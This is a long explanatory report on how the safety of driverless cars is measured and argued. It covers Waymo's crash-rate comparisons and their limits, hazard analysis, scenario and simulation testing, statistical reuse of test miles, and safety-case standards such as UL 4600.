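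Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes, too few to draw a conclusion from. Waymo's three crashes with cyclists were also too few to interpret. They put its rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

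The weakest step is the judgment about whether a person would have called the police. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the data, and found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes would raise the total by about 49, to 113, and Waymo's crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate. This test is harsh on Waymo, because police sometimes attend a crash without filing a report.

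According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". IIHS president David Harkey was more guarded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The paper also notes that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

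The study is only partly independent. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so the researchers had to use Waymo's own figures. Waymo also wrote the descriptions they read. A large error in the mileage would affect both the company's results and the outside ones.

### What about deaths?

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and the hub doesn't list fatal crashes separately. The IIHS data allow a rough check. Human drivers on the surface streets in that study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national rate of deaths per mile partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, including those hit by another driver.

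At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By chance, a fleet that averaged six would have none about 0.25% of the time, one or fewer 1.7% of the time, two or fewer 6% of the time, and three or fewer 15% of the time. Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes classified so far were fatal. The evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes is fairly good if none were fatal and inconclusive if three were.

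None of these counts would give a precise estimate of the improvement. Three fatal crashes, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 90% below the human one to almost 50% above it. The benchmark of six is also rough, because IIHS didn't weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives.

The reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, because the same high-speed impacts cause both. But the evidence doesn't prove that there are fewer deaths. If driverless cars had a rare fault that caused mostly fatal crashes, it might not have appeared in 271 million miles.

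### Roads, cars and empty seats

Waymo wrote most of the analysis and has a product to sell, so its choices deserve testing one at a time. Its crash-rate papers went through peer review, and anyone can download its crash classifications and its miles by small area, so outsiders can redo the calculation with other assumptions.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer.

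The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found for human drivers there. Part of the difference is the correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's figure gives more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's approach is sensible, since crash rates on suburban avenues are a poor guide to the risk of driving downtown. But it makes the size of the San Francisco result depend heavily on a model. With the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate in the city is 64% lower than the human rate rather than 90% lower.

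Some differences remain even after this weighting. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison is a little unfair to it.

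The hub leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to analyse. The record therefore doesn't show how safe Waymo's driverless cars are on freeways, from which California banned them in November. IIHS also left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes took place.

Cars have become safer, and Waymo's fleet is newer than the average car, so the computer can get credit for better equipment, a "risk subsidy" that Koopman and Widen warned about. Insurance claims offer a way to test for this. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 76% fewer property-damage claims against Waymo's cars over 3.8 million miles than against human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study by Swiss Re and Waymo covered about 25 million miles and also compared Waymo's cars with only those human-driven cars from model years 2018 to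 2021. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newer ones. Property claims were 88% and 86% lower.

If those percentages are right, drivers of newer cars had perhaps a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so the equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Claims also don't depend on what people tell the police. But the two studies are not fully independent, because three of the 2024 paper's six authors also wrote crash-rate papers for Waymo.

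Another objection is that driverless taxis are often empty, so they have no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that reports to NHTSA. Among crashes above a set level of severity, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human-driven cars, 28% of those involving driverless cars, and 44% of those involving occupied driverless cars. Leaving out the empty cars therefore removed about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless cars.

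Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% fewer than expected, the same reduction as for injury crashes. Empty seats can't explain that drop in violent collisions, though they may explain some of the drop in injuries.

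A crash rate per mile also hides the traffic that taxis add when they drive empty to collect passengers. With an injury-crash rate 82% below the human one, Waymo could drive five miles for each mile that a person would have driven, and total injury crashes would still fall. Waymo therefore gets the arithmetic wrong when it argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes. A taxi ride that replaces a train journey, though, takes no human driver off the road, so it can only add crashes. The net effect depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled, which crash rates don't measure.

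### Changing software and crashes that didn't happen

Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software since the service began. The company says splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. Both points are fair, but a pooled average can hide a recent decline in safety for some time.

Subtracting the December release of the hub from the June one gives a rough view of the newest 100 million miles. Waymo had about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles in that period, compared with 0.71 before it. The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was 0.32, compared with 0.28 before, a difference that chance could easily produce. So there is no sign at this coarse scale that safety has declined. The subtraction is imperfect because the new release adds Atlanta and may include corrections to older cases.

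A more basic limit of crash counts is that they leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. If a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, those miles still count as crash-free. But the rest of the fleet runs the same software, and another car may make the same mistake when a child is crossing, so regulators have good reason to act before the crash rate changes.

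### The crashes that remain

Waymo's remaining injury crashes are mostly of a different kind from those of human drivers. Almost half are front-to-rear collisions, and in most of these another vehicle seems to have hit the Waymo car. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times. They hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though with so few crashes the true difference could be zero.

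Jang looked at the same pattern across all companies. As a group, human drivers rear-end others exactly as often as they are rear-ended, because every such crash has one driver in each role. The automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one struck them, with an interval of 5 to 23.

Automated cars might cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang finds no sign of this, since the automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still when the crash happened. That is weak evidence, because a car hit while braking hard is also still moving. The rate per mile is better evidence. If sudden braking were a serious problem, other drivers should be running into Waymo's cars more often than they run into each other, and so far they aren't.

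Jang's study also shows how a company's wording can influence readers of its crash reports. Jang used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort thousands of crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the company's account. Jang therefore based the front-to-rear result on the recorded contact points. The IIHS researchers read similar descriptions and may have been influenced in the same way, although they had three readers and discussed their disagreements.

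There is much less evidence about other companies' driverless cars than about Waymo's. Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the company reported no driver or operator of any kind, 455 were Waymo's. This count excludes cars listed as having a remote operator, as Cruise's were. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared both companies with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. At the time, Waymo had reported only about one million miles from its driverless pilot and Cruise about three-quarters of a million across two programmes. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would have only about seven injury crashes in a million miles there, too few for the comparison to show much about injuries.

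Without mileage data, researchers can study what kinds of crashes a company's cars have, but not how often they crash. When Jang left out the company with the most crashes, the remaining automated cars still struck other vehicles only about 14 times for every 100 times they were struck, though the interval ran from 0 to 45. A fleet could have the same ratio and still crash twice as often as human drivers.

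## What evidence can be gathered before a car drives without a person?

A crash record like Waymo's takes years of driverless service to build. Before that service starts, a developer has to analyze what could go wrong and test the software in staged and simulated traffic, then on real streets with a safety driver in the car. This work can uncover dangerous faults, but it can also make a car look safer than it is.

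### Hazard analysis

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, into the path of an automated car travelling at 25 mph. The car could hit the pedestrian because a part fails, such as the computer that controls the brakes. The vehicle-electronics standard ISO 26262 covers faults like this. Engineers rate the hazard on three scales: how severe the injury could be (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for somebody to prevent the harm (C0 to C3).

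The van example gets the top rating on all three. A pedestrian hit at 25 mph may die, cars in cities pass parked vans all day, and nobody is at the wheel to pull the handbrake. That puts the hazard at the highest "automotive safety integrity level", ASIL D. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts involved (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). In a driverless car, ASIL D usually leads to a second, independent way of braking.

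Much of the danger remains even if every part works. For example, no camera or lidar can detect a person through a van. The standard ISO 21448 covers harm that happens without a fault, and Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out its steps in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Engineers identify hazardous behaviour, such as passing a van too fast to stop, and decide how much residual risk they will accept. They then look for design weaknesses that could cause the behaviour and conditions that could trigger it, such as a blocked view or low sun. If the risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the analysis. Otherwise, they test the car in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

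Some arithmetic shows what a design change might look like. Say the pedestrian comes into view 10 metres ahead, the software takes half a second to start braking, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car stops in time only if

0.5v + v² / (2 × 7) ≤ 10

This limits *v* to about 8.8 metres per second, or just under 20 mph. A car that had been doing 25 mph would still be moving at about 18 mph when it reached the pedestrian. Engineers could therefore write a rule that keeps the car below 20 mph beside parked vans. Some risk would remain, since people can step out less than 10 metres away.

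Engineers can also work out how often the car may fail in this situation. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), the allowed chance of hitting a pedestrian in one encounter is the average time between encounters divided by the minimum acceptable time between collisions. The paper assumes 10,000 hours between encounters on urban roads with traffic at 70 km/h. If a regulator accepted one serious collision per 100 million hours, a figure invented for this example, the car could fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Outside a school, where children step out far more often, the same limit would require a much lower failure rate per encounter.

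Analysts can also use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for harm caused by interactions between parts of a system, including the people in it. They map who or what controls what. For each command, they work out whether harm could follow if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or continued for too long. In the van example, a remote assistant might advise the car to drive around the van based on a camera image that doesn't show the person behind it. The person could be harmed even though the assistant followed the procedure and the car followed the advice. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo used STPA to make its test-track work safer, and that a second coordinator has to review each test plan as a result.

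Engineers can do all this before a car exists, when design changes are cheapest. But they can only analyse hazards they have thought of, and the results depend heavily on how they describe them. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation into the Santa Monica collision, it described a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later described a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign. A speed rule written for parked vehicles might not have applied to that queue, even though the waiting cars hid the girl just as well.

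### Scenario-based testing

To test a hazard, engineers turn it into scenarios. They begin with a description in words, called a functional scenario, such as "pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle". They then set ranges for speeds, distances and other quantities, and pick exact values for each test. There are far too many combinations to test them all.

Test results become an estimate of risk only when engineers weight them by how often each scenario occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, multiply a scenario's exposure *e* (how often it comes up) by the probability *p* of a crash when it does and the severity *s* of that crash. Adding up the products for all *n* scenarios in the operational design domain gives the residual risk:

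R = e₁p₁s₁ + e₂p₂s₂ + … + eₙpₙsₙ

Each *p* is an average over many variations of the scenario, so common variations should be weighted more heavily than rare ones. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) recommends storing these weights with the scenarios.

Here is an invented example for 100 million miles of driving, with severity expressed as the chance that a crash causes a serious injury:

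| Scenario | Times it occurs | Chance of a crash | Chance of serious injury in a crash | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 2,000 | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| Another car cuts in sharply | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 |
| Another car runs a red light | 5,000 | 2% | 3% | 3 |
| Total | | | | 6 |

By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 21 such crashes over the same distance, so this car looks more than three times as safe.

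Now suppose the list omits a scenario that occurs once every two million miles, in which another vehicle knocks a pedestrian into the car's path, as happened in front of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023. If the car mishandles 40% of these events, and 80% of its failures cause a serious injury, they add 50 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16 serious-injury crashes. The true total is then 22, slightly more than for human drivers, but the estimate is still 6. More tests of the three listed scenarios would make the developer more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

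Road testing might not reveal the gap either, because a test fleet would have to drive about 6 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering this event at least once.

The weights can also be wrong. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a study whose exposure figures came from experienced human drivers on a set route, but an automated car that brakes earlier or keeps closer to the kerb will get into different situations. The researchers also simulated two triggering conditions without estimating how often they occur, so the effect of these conditions on the total risk is unknown.

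To check its scenario library, Waymo's engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions from supervised test drives, all in conflicts that another road user had started. The library had no scenario covering 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle had left a parking spot or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues argue that the library converges on a representative set as this process continues. Confirming that would take a series of reviews, each finding a smaller share missing.

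### Simulation and the search for failures

Developers run most scenario tests in simulation, because staging thousands of near-collisions for every software release would take too long. Waymo's simulator runs the car's own recognition, prediction and planning software. Most of the sensor data come from a test track, where drivers act out a conflict at a safe distance. Engineers then change the speed or position of the other vehicles to make the conflict urgent. They generate the sensor data artificially for situations too dangerous or awkward to stage, such as high-speed crashes or encounters with trams.

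A simulator can easily make a car look better than it is, for example by leaving out the time the software takes to compute. In its simulator, Waymo gives each software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies that the car can hit without hurting anyone. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

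This is a sensible check, but it has two gaps. The track runs need soft dummy vehicles as targets, and these are limited in top speed and sideways movement, so some conflicts between vehicles can't be checked this way. The check also compares totals, so a false collision in one scenario can cancel out a missed one in another.

Engineers can also use a simulator to look for failures. A search program might vary the timing of a cut-in, find the version that came closest to a crash, and try others like it. This finds faults quickly but doesn't show how common they are. Kusano and colleagues point out that because each release gets a different set of tests, it becomes hard to tell whether the new software is better than the old.

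Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that outside testers use a technique called importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one drive in 100,000, and the simulator makes it happen on one in 10. Cut-ins are then 10,000 times too common, so each crash they cause counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated drives produce 50 such crashes, the estimated rate is

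50 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0000005

or one crash in two million drives. Without importance sampling, the tester would have to simulate about two million drives to expect a single crash. The correction works only if the cut-in rate is right to begin with, and it can't add an event that the simulated traffic never produces.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for reducing road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. Continental, a supplier of driving technology, funded the review and would save money if developers could safely test less, so this conclusion is more credible than the opposite one would have been.

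### Waymo's test against an attentive driver

Waymo compares its software's performance in simulation with that of a model human driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the danger. No real driver is this consistent. The model takes longer to react when a danger builds up gradually than when it appears suddenly:

response time = a + b × (time the danger takes to become clear)

Researchers fitted this line to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road. Waymo uses a lower *a* in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to match a quicker driver. Once the model reacts, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and scores the model on the best outcome. This makes the test harder for the software, because a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

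Before it launched driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran the software through more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict, and to pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. Good results with cars therefore couldn't offset bad ones with pedestrians. An impact with a pedestrian counted as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated chance was at least 10% for an adult or 1.5% for a child.

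The software passed, according to Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo. They don't publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the software narrowly matched the model or easily beat it. Because the scenarios are unweighted, the test also can't produce a crash rate.

The choice of scenarios is a more serious limitation. Waymo concentrated on scenarios hard enough to separate drivers who react quickly from those who react slowly, and saw little use in adding many that an attentive person would handle easily. But software can fail where a person wouldn't. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Waymo relies on other tests to find such failures.

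A smaller study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions, while a model driver prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, compared with 84% for the model driver. It also left less risk than the model driver in every conflict, which is more persuasive than a difference of two collisions. Still, 16 cases from one suburb are few, and Kusano and colleagues had already cited the model driver's 84% figure in 2022, so the study may have tested software several years old.

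Both studies measure how well a car responds once a conflict has begun, but not how well it avoids conflicts. The Santa Monica collision illustrates this limitation. Waymo's test library already included pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars and double-parked trucks. The company claimed that its car hit the girl much more slowly than the model driver would have, which The Robot Report called difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. If the claim is right, the same scene in the test library would not have counted against the software, because both drivers would have hit the girl, leaving them equal on collisions and the software ahead on severity.

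### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over from the system or the system hands back control. For years, California required companies testing there to report their disengagements, and the press ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. One drives in a crowded city centre and has 50 disengagements, of which one prevented a collision. The other drives on quiet motorways and has 10, of which three prevented collisions. The second company looks five times better on disengagements per mile, although its software would have crashed three times as often, and on easier roads. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which makes testing more dangerous.

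A disengagement count does not separate necessary interventions from needless ones. Salako and Muhammad studied what happens when reliability records lack this detail. In their made-up example, a safety monitor decides 50,000 times whether the car should brake. It gets 49,996 decisions right, raises two false alarms and misses two real dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", they could be four needless stops or four missed pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

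A better approach is to work out what each disengagement prevented. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not taken over, and published the predicted contacts along with the real ones. This method puts a company at much less of a disadvantage for having cautious safety drivers. The simulations depend on guesses about what other people would have done. For example, a cyclist who swerved when the car braked might not have swerved otherwise.

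### Do old miles still count?

Earlier test miles become less relevant when developers change their software or move into new cities, and they do both often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that tests are evidence only for the version tested, and that carrying results over to a new version is probably not feasible for machine-learned parts because nobody can explain the models well enough. Taken literally, this means developers would have to restart their count of test miles after every update. But simply adding old miles to new ones assumes that nothing important has changed.

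Conservative Bayesian inference gives some weight to miles driven earlier. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a "prior", which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, but might be able to defend a more limited statement, such as the example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The conservative method takes only that statement and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

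Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000. In the worst case there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. After *n* scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence C is

C = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

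After 200 scenarios without a failure, the confidence level C rises only from 80% to 82.7%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 such scenarios, compared with about 3,000 under the usual formula, which assumes no prior confidence.

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao extended this method, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, to a car that has driven safely through one winter and is now driving in summer. Their assessor is 80% confident in the car for each season and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They base the 90% on the share of driving made up of difficult scenarios, which is 9% in summer and 14% in winter, but they give no formula for deriving the 90% from those shares.

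Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that if a car completes 200 summer scenarios without failing, and there is no winter evidence, we can be 84.4% confident that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%, which they estimate is about what 120 more summer scenarios would add. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't rule out the 10% chance that the car does worse in summer.

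These percentages look too high. Without winter evidence, the problem reduces to the formula above, which gives 82.7%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the following prior meets all the stated conditions:

| Chance | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---:|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
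| 10% | never | just over 1 in 1,000 |

It gives a confidence of about 85%, so the worst-case confidence can't be higher than that. The paper omits its proof, which may use a further assumption. If the proof doesn't, old miles are worth even less than the paper's calculation suggests.

The method also treats scenarios as independent, but two drives down the same wet street are not really two separate tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption and found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate. They also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

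The value of earlier miles as evidence depends on how the assessor justifies the claim that the new situation is no worse. For a new city, developers can measure the differences. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its cars recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler. Crowds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, and scooter and skateboard riders passed close and fast 17 times as often in the two new areas. Speed limits were lower and there were no roundabouts, which helps. But those figures could not have given anyone 90% confidence that San Francisco was no worse, so the Chandler miles were weak evidence of safety there.

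Software updates are harder to judge. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work, though Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that apply similar methods to a changed vehicle. A developer can compare the old and new versions on the same scenario library, as Waymo does. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one because the car now braked early and hard where it used to pass close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the release still met the criteria. Engineers could examine that change because the library included the scenario, but retraining a neural network can also change how the car behaves in scenes that nobody has listed.

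Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for starting a service while there is still little evidence. The developer begins with a limited deployment and predicts safe operation only for a short period. If that period passes without a failure, this supports a prediction for the next, larger stage. Starting small limits how many people a mistaken prediction can harm.

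## How is a safety case argued, and when should it be believed?

A developer that wants to remove the person from the car has to explain why its hazard analyses, simulations and test miles, taken together, justify doing so. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, rail and medical device industries wrote safety cases long before carmakers did. The basic reason for writing one, according to Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), is that no single piece of evidence captures the whole of safety.

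Every safety case starts from a claim, such as "the car can stop within 12 metres from 20 mph". Evidence, such as a set of track tests, supports the claim. The argument explains why the evidence is enough, and usually rests on assumptions, for example that the fleet's tyres are as good as the test car's. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate, such as that all the tests took place on a dry track.

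### Yielding at a crossing

For example, a safety case might include the claim that "the car yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings within its domain". The car and all the figures in this example are invented.

The terms of the claim need defining first. Here, "yields" means that no pedestrian has to stop, hurry or step back because of the car. Avoiding a collision is not enough, because few would say that a car yielded if it frightened people into jumping back. The operational design domain is city streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph, by day or night, in any weather except snow and fog. No car will yield every time, so the developer also needs to set a maximum failure rate, say one in 100,000 encounters.

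To yield, the car has to identify the crossing ahead, detect the pedestrian, predict that the pedestrian will cross, and stop. If it fails to yield, at least one of these steps must have failed. If all four are reliable enough, the main claim follows.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows a crossing is ahead | A survey that checked the map against every street | The city paints a new crossing after the survey |
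| It detects the pedestrian in time to stop | Miss rates for the camera and the lidar in test drives | Both sensors miss the same person |
| It recognises that the pedestrian is going to cross | Predictions compared with what recorded pedestrians did | Wheelchair users are rare in the recordings |
| It stops before the crossing | Track tests on wet and dry roads, with and without a brake fault | Tyres wear down in service |

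Some of these defeaters are easy to address. The cars can report markings that don't match the map, and mechanics can measure tyres. Detection is the weakest part of the argument, because the developer has calculated the most important number instead of measuring it.

Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does the lidar. The developer multiplies the two rates and concludes that both sensors miss the same person only once in a million encounters, well within the safety limit. The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, list assuming independence among the mistakes they have seen in safety arguments for automated cars.

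Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain at night, when each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians. To average one miss in 1,000 overall, each sensor must miss about one in 2,000 the rest of the time. The chance that both miss the same person is then

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

or one in 40,000. That is 25 times the developer's figure, and two and a half times the failure rate allowed for the whole claim. Both measured miss rates were correct. The error was in the argument that joined them.

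Nearly all of these double misses happen on rainy nights, so the obvious fix is to remove heavy rain at night from the car's domain. This adds new subclaims, because the car must detect the rain, recognise that it has left its domain, and respond safely. The last is easy to forget. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar argument for an automated truck from a general template. The template includes claims that the truck measures conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its domain, but no claim that it then manoeuvres to a safe stop. The paper adds the missing claim and concludes that the template needs correcting too, since other developers might reuse it.

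The second repair is to measure how often the car misses pedestrians, without assuming that its two sensors fail independently. Even in dry weather, a bus shelter could hide the same person from both. The developer could put its own cameras at crossings, have people mark every pedestrian in the footage, and count how many the car missed. Showing with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. Fifty test cars that each met 40 pedestrians a day at these crossings would need five months, with no changes to their software. Until then, the developer could make the cars approach every crossing slowly enough to stop even if they detect a pedestrian late.

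Some defeaters are harder to think of. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a neural network that has learned, from an accidental pattern in its training data, to use the colour of people's shirts to predict whether they will step into the road. Testers would have no reason to vary shirt colour. Koopman, Kane and Black also point out that a car can pass a test by luck, for example if its planner happens to choose a path that misses a pedestrian dummy the car hasn't detected. Engineers therefore need to check both that the car detected the dummy and that it didn't hit it.

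### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is meant to help developers of automated vehicles avoid overlooking topics in a safety case. It is largely a long list of such topics, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance, and the behaviour of people near the car. The developer must address the ones that apply and justify leaving out the rest, and an independent assessor checks the result.

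UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require particular tests. An assessor applying it to the crossing example could object that the case ignores wheelchair users, but would find no threshold for deciding whether one failure in 100,000 is too many. Leaving these choices open is sensible for a technology whose designs differ so much. But it means that a pedestrian can conclude from "conforms to UL 4600" only that the developer has considered the right subjects, not that the car is safe.

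ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification a step short of a full international standard, gives guidance on the whole process of designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with safety built in from the start. The safety argument draws on the results of that work. UL 4600 is closer to a checklist for the finished argument, although developers can also use it to plan the work.

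It matters more when engineers write the argument than which document they follow. According to Loba and colleagues, carmakers commonly leave it until just before release. The engineers then tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. In the crossing example, they would have separate miss rates for the camera and the lidar, and might never ask how often both miss at once. If they had drafted the argument first, they could have designed the test drives to measure that.

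Standards have not settled how companies should build a case for deployment, and Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) states that the industry has no consensus on the question.

### How Waymo argues

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case upwards from the methods it already uses. For each method, Waymo claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. For the simulated comparison with an attentive human driver, the first claim requires justifying the use of that driver as the standard, and the second depends on whether the simulations were realistic and covered enough situations.

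Waymo checks these claims through what it calls a case credibility assessment. Reviewers consider whether each criterion is reasonable, whether all the criteria together support the overall conclusion, and whether the evidence is rigorous and broad enough. They also check that employees follow the written procedures. Waymo writes the arguments in plain language in a table, with one column for limitations and another for alternatives it rejected and why. One limitation of the attentive-driver test is that it covers only conflicts that other road users start.

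*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Waymo staff, sets out 12 criteria for deciding whether to release a new version of the software. Several concern driving, such as predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic law and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern whether engineers have finished necessary work, such as the hazard analysis. The employee in charge of each method reports to a steering committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, for instance by capping the fleet's mileage, ruling out driving in denser fog or starting with only part of the fleet.

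Waymo has no formula for combining the 12 results. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one number, so the board has to weigh them by judgment. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked entire deployments. This avoids false precision, but it makes the decision hard to check. If a release did well on 11 criteria and poorly around pedestrians, an outsider could not tell from the published method what the board would decide.

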